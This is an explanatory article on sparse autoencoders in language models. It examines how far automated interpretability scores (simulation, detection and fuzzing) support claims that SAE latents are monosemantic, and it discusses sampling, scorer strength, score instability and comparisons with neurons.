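# Automated interpretability scores as evidence that sparse autoencoder latents are monosemantic

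## Sparse autoencoders and the claim that their latents are monosemantic

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few units, called latents, from a very large set called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, such as Hebrew text or DNA sequences, which would make it monosemantic. Since 2023, much of the evidence for this has come from automated interpretability scores. A language model writes a short explanation of what makes a latent fire, and the score measures how well a model can predict the latent's firing from that explanation. How much a high score proves depends on what "monosemantic" means, and the term needs a more precise definition.

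### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every layer, represents each token as a list of numbers called its activation vector. In the MLP, one part of the layer, each number is the output of one neuron. The simplest way to try to understand the model would be to look at each neuron separately and see what makes it fire.

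It is hard to understand a language model by studying its neurons one at a time, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Knowing that such a neuron has fired therefore tells us little about what the model is processing. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Image models also have polysemantic neurons, and the classic example is one that fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

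The usual explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, which combines many neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like a faint trace of many others. This interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they are then rarely active together. In the paper's smallest demonstration, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were nearly always present, but stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon, when each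 was absent 90 per cent of the time.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about real language models, and it isn't the only way to get a polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which one neuron is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive, equally common features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two of the four, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that dictionary methods can find interpretable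 directions even where there is no superposition. So interpretable latents, if an SAE does produce them, don't confirm the superposition hypothesis that motivated SAEs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that an activation vector really is a sum of a few directions from a long list. An SAE tries to recover the list. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, it has an encoder and a decoder:

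$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here *x* is the activation vector, with *d* entries, and *z* has *n* entries, one per latent, where *n* is usually much larger than *d*. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent either has a positive activation (it fires) or is off. Each column of the decoder matrix is one latent's direction, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

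$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' activations weighted by λ. Implementations typically fix each decoder column at length one, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors. Most of their analysis concerns one with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons.

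A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activation vectors using few latents. The loss does not measure whether each latent represents a single concept, but researchers hope that training for sparsity will make latents monosemantic.

Two later designs produce sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations for each token. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces the JumpReLU autoencoder, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of the size of their activations.

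That number is called L0. For a single token, it is the count of latents with non-zero activation; for an autoencoder, papers report the mean over many tokens. A latent's activation density is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. The densities of all the latents add up to the mean L0, so a dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 128 has an average density of about 0.4 per cent. Some latents fire much more often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found some that fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens, though these made up less than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary of about 131,000, or fewer than 80 latents. Latents with a density above about 10 per cent are called dense, and Sun and Stolfo (2025) set out to explain them in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*.

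### Latents and features

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes latents, which are part of the autoencoder, from features, which are concepts that the language model itself uses, or directions that represent them. It says only that a latent *may* encode a feature. Much of the earlier literature, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, calls both "features", which makes it easy to assume that latents match the model's features instead of testing whether they do.

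Features are hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it would include a mixture of cat and car. The second, "any property that humans understand", excludes properties that a model has discovered and people haven't. They loosely settled on the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues use a criterion closer to a test, requiring that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and also be causally relevant to it.

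A latent can miss this standard in at least two ways. First, it might track a pattern in the text that the model's later layers never use, because an SAE learns from activations, which reflect the statistics of the text as well as the workings of the model. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility and address it by looking at effects on the model's output. Second, a latent in a larger SAE might combine features that the network represents separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE learns six latents and needs two of them for a blue square. A larger one can lower its sparsity penalty by learning nine latents, one per combination, and using just one at a time. Its "blue square" latent might fire only on blue squares, but the network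 has no such unit. The paper reports something similar in a real model, where a latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

So a latent can be monosemantic without being a feature. Automated interpretability scores bear much more directly on whether a latent is monosemantic than on whether it is a feature.

### Four conditions

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) defines an ideal monosemantic latent as one that fires only on text corresponding to a single real-world feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) requires one concept per latent, relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, and treats automated scores as evidence for this property, not as the property itself. Bricken and colleagues made the idea easier to check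 by listing separate claims to establish for each latent they studied. Together, these give four conditions on a latent *i* and a proposed concept *c*.

1. Specificity: when the latent fires, the concept is present. This is the probability P(*c* | *zᵢ* > 0), and it should stay high for weak activations as well as strong ones.
2. Sensitivity: when the concept is present, the latent fires. This is P(*zᵢ* > 0 | *c*).
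3. Unity: *c* is one concept and not a list of unrelated ones joined by "or".
4. Matching effects: raising or removing the latent's activation changes the model's output in the way that *c* would lead one to expect.

The DNA latent in *Towards Monosemanticity* shows what it takes to check a claim of monosemanticity. Bricken and colleagues wrote a small program to detect DNA by comparing how probable a string would be as a random sequence of the letters A, T, C and G with how probable it was in ordinary training text. The program's output had a correlation of 0.8 with the latent's activity. They then read the cases where the two disagreed. In all but two, the text was DNA and the program had missed it because of something like a space between triplets. The latent's sensitivity was also good, though it could stay inactive for the first few tokens of a sequence. The output tokens that the latent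 made most likely were all combinations of nucleotides, such as AGT and GCC. This is about as clean as the evidence gets, but Bricken and colleagues say they picked such cases because they were easy, and no similarly short program could recognise a concept like text about fantasy games.

Sensitivity belongs on the list because specificity alone is too easy to satisfy. Any latent's specificity approaches 100 per cent if the concept is made wide enough, and every latent is perfectly specific to "text". But the wider the concept, the more of its occurrences the latent misses, so measuring sensitivity penalises vague descriptions. Low sensitivity doesn't itself show that a latent responds to several things. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires on only some apostrophes, for example, and Bricken and colleagues regard specificity as the more important of the two for ruling out polysemanticity.

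Low sensitivity also means that a concept can be present when its latent doesn't fire. *A is for Absorption* (2024) examines a latent that seems to fire on tokens beginning with S but doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Another latent, tied to the token "short", carried the first-letter information instead, and removing that latent had by far the largest effect on the model's knowledge of the spelling. The label "starts with S" looked right on the examples where the first latent fired, but using that latent to detect words starting with S would have missed "short".

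### Two hard cases

The third condition causes the most trouble, because people can disagree about what counts as one concept.

One latent in the smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, which has 512 latents, fires most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical prose. This is a single concept, narrower than either the word or the subject, because the latent needs both at once. However, the latent also fires on words such as "special" and "this", and those firings are errors under the label "the word *the* in mathematics". Its effect on the output suggests a better label, since it raises the probability of words like "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". It seems to mark the point in a mathematical text where a noun phrase is about to continue, and the firings on "special" and "this" fit that description. Under this wider label, the latent passes on specificity and effects, but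 its sensitivity would need a fresh check on all the other words that can come before a noun in mathematics.

In larger dictionaries the same latent splits. One of the resulting latents responds to "the" in machine learning text and predicts "dataset" and "classifier", while others respond to it in abstract algebra or in gravitation and field theory. This shouldn't count against the original latent, because almost any concept divides into finer ones, and hardly any latent would be monosemantic if that ruled it out. But the splitting does show that a verdict of "one concept" must specify a level of detail, as Zhang and Wang insist.

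If a latent fires on any text that is not in English, it is unclear whether "non-English" is one concept or a short name for French, Russian, Korean, Arabic and so on. Bricken and colleagues describe a similar neuron, which fires on a mixture of non-English languages and promotes tokens that include Russian and Korean ones. They read it as polysemantic and explain that two languages seldom occur in the same place, so a network can let them share a neuron with little harm to its performance. A defender of the monosemantic reading could reply that the neuron tells English from everything else, which is useful to a model trained mostly on English.

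Specificity can't settle whether the unit represents non-English text in general or a list of particular languages, because every firing is on non-English text under either reading. Sensitivity helps, because "non-English" describes the unit fairly if it fires on all foreign languages, including rare ones, but not if it fires on some and hardly at all on others. The neuron looks more like the second case, with Arabic script making up only a small part of its activity. The effect on the output also matters, since a latent adds the same direction to the activations whenever it fires. A general push away from English words would fit the broad label well, but promoting Korean tokens in the middle of a Russian sentence would be odd for a language detector. On this evidence the neuron is polysemantic at the level of single languages, which seems the right level, since even the 512-latent dictionary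 had separate latents for French and German. A latent with even coverage and a generic effect would instead be monosemantic for a coarse concept.

Zhang and Wang imagine an easier case, a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles. The label "proper names" would cover both, but the latent fires on almost no other proper names.

### Why automatic evaluation became necessary

Checking four conditions takes a person a lot of time, and the training loss can't replace that check. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working and found none satisfactory. Gao and colleagues explain that reconstruction and sparsity are not enough, because an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent each time, and its latents would have no meaningful structure.

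The remaining method is for people to read the text that activates each latent. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The paper calls the method "labor intensive" and says the sample is small, even though the dictionary had only 4,096 latents. Within a year, Gao and colleagues had trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, about 7 per cent of them dead (never firing over a long run of tokens). They also cite an Anthropic dictionary of 34 million latents, of which 12 million were alive. At five minutes per latent, reading the live latents in the GPT-4 dictionary once would take more than 1.2 million hours.

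Cunningham and colleagues already faced the problem with dictionaries of a few thousand latents. To find out whether their latents were less polysemantic than neurons, they needed a measure that a machine could compute for each latent. They used a procedure that OpenAI had introduced for neurons, in which a language model both writes the explanations and checks them.

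## How an automated interpretability score is computed

Researchers compute automated interpretability scores in four steps. They run a large amount of text through the language model under study and record where a latent or neuron fires. They give some of the text that made it fire to another model, the explainer, which writes a short explanation. A third model, called the simulator or scorer, uses the explanation to predict the firing on further text. The researchers then score how closely these predictions match the real activations.

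### Simulation scoring

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. They recorded each neuron's activations on a large set of text excerpts. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give the size of this set as 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, while Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, give it as 50,000. GPT-4 received the excerpts with the strongest activations, written as a list of tokens with a number beside each, and replied with a short description of the neuron.

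GPT-4 then received the description and some excerpts it had not seen, without their activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. In the code that OpenAI released, the scale runs from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. The prediction for a token is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability that the simulator gives to each. The score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations *s* and the real activations *a* over all the tokens *t* in the test:

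$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfectly correlated with the neuron's activations, and a score of 0 means they are uncorrelated. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the score, so the simulator has to predict the pattern of activations but not their scale.

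Correlation is a cheaper stand-in for what Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard, ablation scoring. In this test, the simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones while GPT-2 runs, and the score depends on how far the model's output changes:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m_s(x)\,\|\,m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m_\mu(x)\,\|\,m(x))\big]}$$

Here *m*(*x*) is the model's normal prediction of the next token, *m_s*(*x*) is its prediction with the simulated activations, and *m_μ*(*x*) is its prediction with the neuron held at its average value. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the constant average. Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for this score and mostly used correlation, because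 ablation scoring takes a lot of compute.

### A worked example

A 2023 post on sparse coding describes a latent from a small dictionary trained on the model Pythia-70M. GPT-4 explained the latent as the dollar sign in financial data. One text that strongly activates it contains the prices £5.99, €6.99 and $9.99. In a stretch of fourteen tokens, its activation was 5.51 on "£", 3.73 on "€", 4.88 on "$" and zero on the other eleven.

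Suppose a simulator takes the explanation "the dollar sign" literally and predicts 1 on "$" and 0 on every other token. The real activations average 1.01 over the fourteen tokens, so the numerator of the correlation is 4.88 − 1.01 = 3.87. The denominator is 7.07, which gives a correlation of about 0.55. If the explanation is "currency symbols" and the simulator predicts 1 on all three symbols, the numerator is 11.10, the denominator is 11.27, and the correlation is about 0.98. The correlation is slightly below 1 because the simulator predicts the same value for three symbols whose real activations differ.

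Both correlations are calculated from this one text and do not come from the post. The post's score for the latent, 0.38, covers a test set of ten text fragments, five that activate the latent strongly and five random ones. The post says that a broader explanation covering other currency symbols would probably have scored better on this example. The latent is the same in both calculations, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.98 comes entirely from the wording of the explanation.

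The choice of test text can also change the score. Suppose the explanation is "prices" and the simulator predicts 1 on all twelve tokens from "£" onwards. The correlation on this text is 0.21. Now add a second text of fourteen tokens that contains no prices, where the latent is inactive and the simulator correctly predicts 0. The correlation over both texts is 0.39, although the predictions on the first text have not changed.

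### Top-and-random or random-only

Random text is representative of how a neuron behaves, but most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain very little firing to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore reported top-and-random scores, which mix random excerpts with those where the neuron fires most strongly, as well as scores on random text alone. Rare firing would be a bigger problem for SAE latents. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has only about a 3 per cent chance of firing anywhere in five random excerpts of 64 tokens, and if it never fires, the correlation is undefined.

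Atkinson and Feucht give a further reason for the mixture. There may be no short and accurate explanation of everything a polysemantic neuron does, but they thought it was still worth testing the method as if polysemanticity were solved. That was a reasonable way to test an explanation method, but it is awkward when the scores are used as evidence about polysemanticity, because the top activations may reflect only one of the things a unit responds to.

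The sparse-coding post found the same problem as in the "prices" example. It studied directions in the residual stream, the running sum of activations that passes from layer to layer. Some of these directions stay highly active throughout a passage made up mostly of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" separated those passages from random text well enough to produce good top-and-random scores, but it explained almost nothing about which tokens within a passage had higher activations than others. The post therefore reported separate scores for top fragments and random fragments.

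Even when the test included top activations, most neurons scored badly. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues then searched layer 10 for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons. They started from random directions and alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to raise its correlation with the simulated activations. The average score rose to 0.718, which shows that a direction can be optimised for the score itself.

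### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that scoring SAE latents doesn't require this much detail. A latent is off on nearly all tokens, so most of the variation in its activity comes from whether it is on at all. They treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate text on which the latent fires from text on which it doesn't.

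They recorded activations on 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they gave their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The test used 100 further excerpts on which the latent fired, ten from each decile of its activation distribution, and 100 on which it didn't.

In detection scoring, the scorer reads the explanation and five shuffled excerpts, and answers yes or no to whether each excerpt as a whole matches the explanation. The positives are excerpts on which the latent fires, and the negatives are randomly chosen excerpts on which it doesn't. The scorer doesn't have to identify which token made the latent fire.

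Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are right. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, described one version in a July 2024 post. The latent fires somewhere in every excerpt. In the positives, the marks are on the tokens where it fired, and in the negatives they are on randomly chosen tokens where it did not. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues use has an example about the tight end position in American football. Marks on "tight end" in a sentence about a Patriots player are right, and marks on "about" and "men" in a sentence about line coaches are wrong.

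The score is either the share of correct answers or an AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random positive above a random negative. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, guessing gives 0.5 on either measure. When Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer random explanations, the median score was 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing.

They also estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each, with either of two scorers:

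| Method | Input tokens per latent | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which companies selling access to the strongest closed models don't supply. At these prices, scoring the 16 million latents of the GPT-4 dictionary would cost about $94,000 by detection with Llama, but about $35 million by token-by-token simulation with Claude. This difference is probably the main reason detection and fuzzing became the usual choice for large dictionaries.

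Fuzzing and detection don't measure quite the same thing as simulation. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One latent, explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the right verbs once they were marked, but verbs like "is" appear in so much text that it couldn't use the explanation to tell which excerpts would activate the latent. Another latent, explained as web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which parts of the address the latent fired on. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

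### Which activations go into the sample

The choice of examples affects both the explanation and the test. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from a latent's top activations with explanations written from examples taken evenly from every level of activation, and tested both on the whole range. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for explanations from top activations and 0.77 for those from the whole range. The median detection scores were 0.72 and 0.74.

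Scores for single latents can change much more, in either direction. For one latent, an explanation written from the top activations described buffers, things that separate or protect, and scored 0.74 on detection. An explanation written from examples across the whole range also included cushions, zones, "buff" and Buffy, and scored 0.93. For a second latent, the top activations led to a clear explanation about food, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden the weakness of explanations written from top examples.

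Even with a fixed sampling rule, much still depends on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same latents while changing the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer or the wording of the explanation. They used about 250 latents at a time, from SAEs trained on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each change they computed an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is close to 1 if each latent keeps its score, and around 0 if scores from one run don't predict which latents will score well in the next.

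With a new random draw, the intraclass correlation was about zero for simulation scores on both models (−0.02 and −0.05) and only slightly higher for detection scores (0.18 and 0.07). The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Scores also changed a lot with a different corpus. Part of that change could be legitimate, since a latent for code should score differently on Wikipedia, but scores were also unstable between two corpora of general web text.

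Averages were much steadier than individual latents' scores. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, although the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. Paulo and colleagues likewise found a median detection score of 0.74 on one corpus and 0.76 on another. So the mean for a whole dictionary is more trustworthy than any one latent's score.

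Van der Ben and colleagues' results may be less stable than those of a larger evaluation would be. Each of their corpora had 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. At that size, some latents have very few activating examples, and requiring at least ten would have removed 51 per cent of the Apertus latents. An intraclass correlation is also low if the latents are all about equally easy to explain, because there are then few stable differences between them.

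Their comparison of SAE designs is harder to dismiss. Researchers use automated scores to compare designs, including in SAEBench, a public benchmark suite for SAEs. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores and the SAE design for less than 7 per cent. Design accounted for at most 11 per cent of the variation in any score, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50 per cent. A small difference between the scores in two papers is therefore weak evidence that one SAE is better, unless both papers used the same corpus and several draws.

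### Easy and hard negatives

In a detection test, the positives measure the latent's specificity under the explanation. The negatives measure its sensitivity, because an explanation that is too broad also covers text on which the latent is silent.

EleutherAI's post takes an example from Gao and colleagues, a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad. Suppose that the latent fires on one excerpt in 1,000, that "stop" appears in one in 100, and that the explanation is scored on 100 positives and 100 random negatives. All the positives contain "stop", but only about one of the negatives does. The explanation therefore gets about 199 of the 200 excerpts right, an accuracy of 99.5 per cent, even though the latent fires on only a tenth of the excerpts that contain "stop".

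This kind of score barely changes when the explanation becomes ten times too broad. Similarly, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (ICML 2025) found that many common metrics give the same score after massive changes to the concept labels.

Harder negatives would contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI looked for such cases by taking text that activates latents with similar decoder directions, but left the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for latents that fire together. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations couldn't distinguish a latent from similar ones, but they don't say how much their scores would fall on harder negatives. In another test, EleutherAI asked a model to write ten texts that fit each explanation. For a significant fraction of explanations, none of the texts activated the latent.

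### The ratio of positives to negatives

EleutherAI's detection test had 50 positives and 20 negatives for each latent, so a scorer that always answered yes would be right 71 per cent of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, which would give the same scorer 50 per cent. Paulo and colleagues used equal numbers of positives and negatives, so plain accuracy doesn't reward a scorer for always answering yes. They didn't vary the ratio, so their results don't show how much the ratio matters in practice.

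A test with equal numbers of positives and negatives still has a far higher share of positives than ordinary text. Suppose a scorer labels 95 per cent of the positives and 95 per cent of the negatives correctly. On the balanced test, 95 per cent of its yes answers are correct. If the latent fires on one excerpt in 1,000, as in the "stop" example, only about 2 per cent of the scorer's yes answers on ordinary text would be correct, because the 5 per cent of negatives it mislabels would far outnumber the positives. AUROC has the same limitation, since it doesn't depend on the ratio of positives to negatives.

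### The strength of the explainer and the scorer

Paulo and colleagues also swapped the models that write and test the explanations. The table gives the median scores:

| Model | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Explainer: Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Explainer: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Explainer: a person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
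| Scorer: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Scorer: Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Scorer: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Going from the small Llama model to the large one added four to six points to the detection and fuzzing scores, whether the model was writing the explanations or testing them. Using Claude instead of the large Llama model made little difference to these scores. Scores on simulation, a harder task, did improve with Claude as the scorer. The simulation scores and the scores for human explanations come from only about 100 latents.

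These differences matter when comparing dictionaries. On Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues reported a median detection score of 0.74 for a dictionary with 131,000 latents and 0.70 for one with 16,000. If the two scores had come from different papers, a weaker scorer for the larger dictionary could have hidden this 0.04 advantage.

A strong explainer is also less sensitive to how researchers present the examples. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain text followed by its most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score for GPT-2 neurons rose from 0.172 to 0.212. With GPT-4, it stayed at about 0.174.

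The most recent comparison, by van der Ben and colleagues, used Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini as explainers and kept Gemini Flash as the scorer. Detection scores were the most stable, with intraclass correlations of 0.75 on Pythia-160M and 0.85 on Apertus-8B, compared with 0.30 and 0.13 for fuzzing. Fuzzing scores were nearly as unstable when only the wording of the explanation changed (0.24 and 0.27), whereas detection and simulation both stayed above 0.8. EleutherAI had already noticed that its scorer, Llama 3 70B, was very bad at recognising wrongly marked examples, and suggested that the task might be too hard. This instability makes fuzzing a poor choice as the only score, even though it tracks simulation more closely than detection does. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't vary the scorer, so it is still unclear how much a stronger one would help.

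### What the number measures

An automated interpretability score measures how well one scorer, given one explanation, predicted a latent's activity on a chosen sample of text. It doesn't measure how many concepts the latent responds to.

A latent can score low for reasons other than polysemanticity. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. This effect is easy to describe, but the inputs that activate the latent have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. OpenAI also notes that a neuron might represent a single concept for which people have no word.

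An explanation that scores well on one sample of text may do worse on another. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons more strictly by checking whether each neuron fired on all the text that referred to the concept in its explanation and on no other text. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

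## The argument from high scores to monosemantic latents

A high score alone doesn't show that a latent is monosemantic, and the papers that made SAEs popular argued mainly by comparison. Researchers scored latents and other units, usually neurons, by the same procedure, and the latents scored higher.

### Latents against neurons, PCA and ICA

Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1,024 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, and compared them with four other ways of choosing directions. The default basis treats each dimension as a unit, as one would a neuron. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose activations are least like a bell curve. The fourth method chose directions at random. They scored 150 units from each method by simulation,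 with GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the simulator, on a mixture of strongly activating and random text.

In the early layers, the SAE latents had much higher average scores than any of the alternatives, but this lead shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the other methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs might work less well in later layers. They also thought the scoring might be at fault, because later latents tend to respond to more complex patterns and are often easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the explainer never saw.

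An SAE latent also has an advantage unrelated to finding better directions, because it is off below a threshold, whereas a PCA direction is active on everything to one side of a plane. To test whether this explained the gap in scores, Cunningham and colleagues limited PCA and ICA to the *K* most active directions on each token, where *K* was the average number of active latents in an SAE. This closed only a small part of the gap. SAE latents also still scored higher on random text alone, although the scores were lower.

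The scores were modest. The paper lists the first five latents in layer 1, whose order is arbitrary, and they scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of about 0.31. The negative score belonged to the explanation "actions performed by a subject or object", and it means the simulator's predictions correlated slightly negatively with the latent's real activations. Results for the MLP layers were mixed because many latents never fired. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents may have been active enough to score.

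### Human and automated ratings in a one-layer transformer

Earlier work, including Bricken and colleagues' own, relied on top activations, which make many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic. To avoid this, Bricken and colleagues drew examples evenly from the whole range of activation strengths. They then compared the 4,096 latents in their dictionary with the transformer's 512 neurons in three ways.

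The first was the blind human rating, in which the annotator tried to form a hypothesis about each unit. He scored his confidence in the hypothesis, how well the activating text and the promoted output tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. The maximum was 14, and Bricken and colleagues considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

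The second was a version of simulation scoring. Claude 2 wrote an explanation from 49 examples and used it to predict activations on 60 other nine-token examples. The score was the rank correlation between the 540 predictions and the real activations, and latents again scored significantly higher than neurons.

For the third comparison, Claude received the explanation and 100 output tokens, and judged which tokens would plausibly follow when the unit fired. Half the tokens were random and half were among those that the unit made most likely, leaving out the top ten because the explainer had already seen them. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is a valuable check because the training loss doesn't directly reward agreement between what a latent responds to and what it promotes.

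Bricken and colleagues don't believe that their latents are completely monosemantic, since some polysemanticity may be hidden in the weak activations. They also left out 168 latents that never fired and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million, together 11 per cent of the dictionary. Almost none of the 292 were interpretable.

An appendix to the paper gives a more serious reason for caution. Half of the test examples came from text on which the latent fires, although it fires on a far smaller share of ordinary text. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the examples to correct for this, many latents' scores fell almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. As with balanced detection tests, false alarms that look rare in the test can far outnumber the real firings on ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues consider the weighted score faulty because it rewards explanations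 for predicting zero almost everywhere. This is a fair objection to comparing latents with neurons on this measure, but the false alarms are still errors in the explanations.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested whether results from such small models would carry over to a large one. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They repeated the simulation test on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, with Claude 3 Opus as both explainer and simulator. On average, the latents were significantly more interpretable than the neurons. For 82 per cent of the latents they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3, so most of these latents did not simply duplicate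 a neuron.

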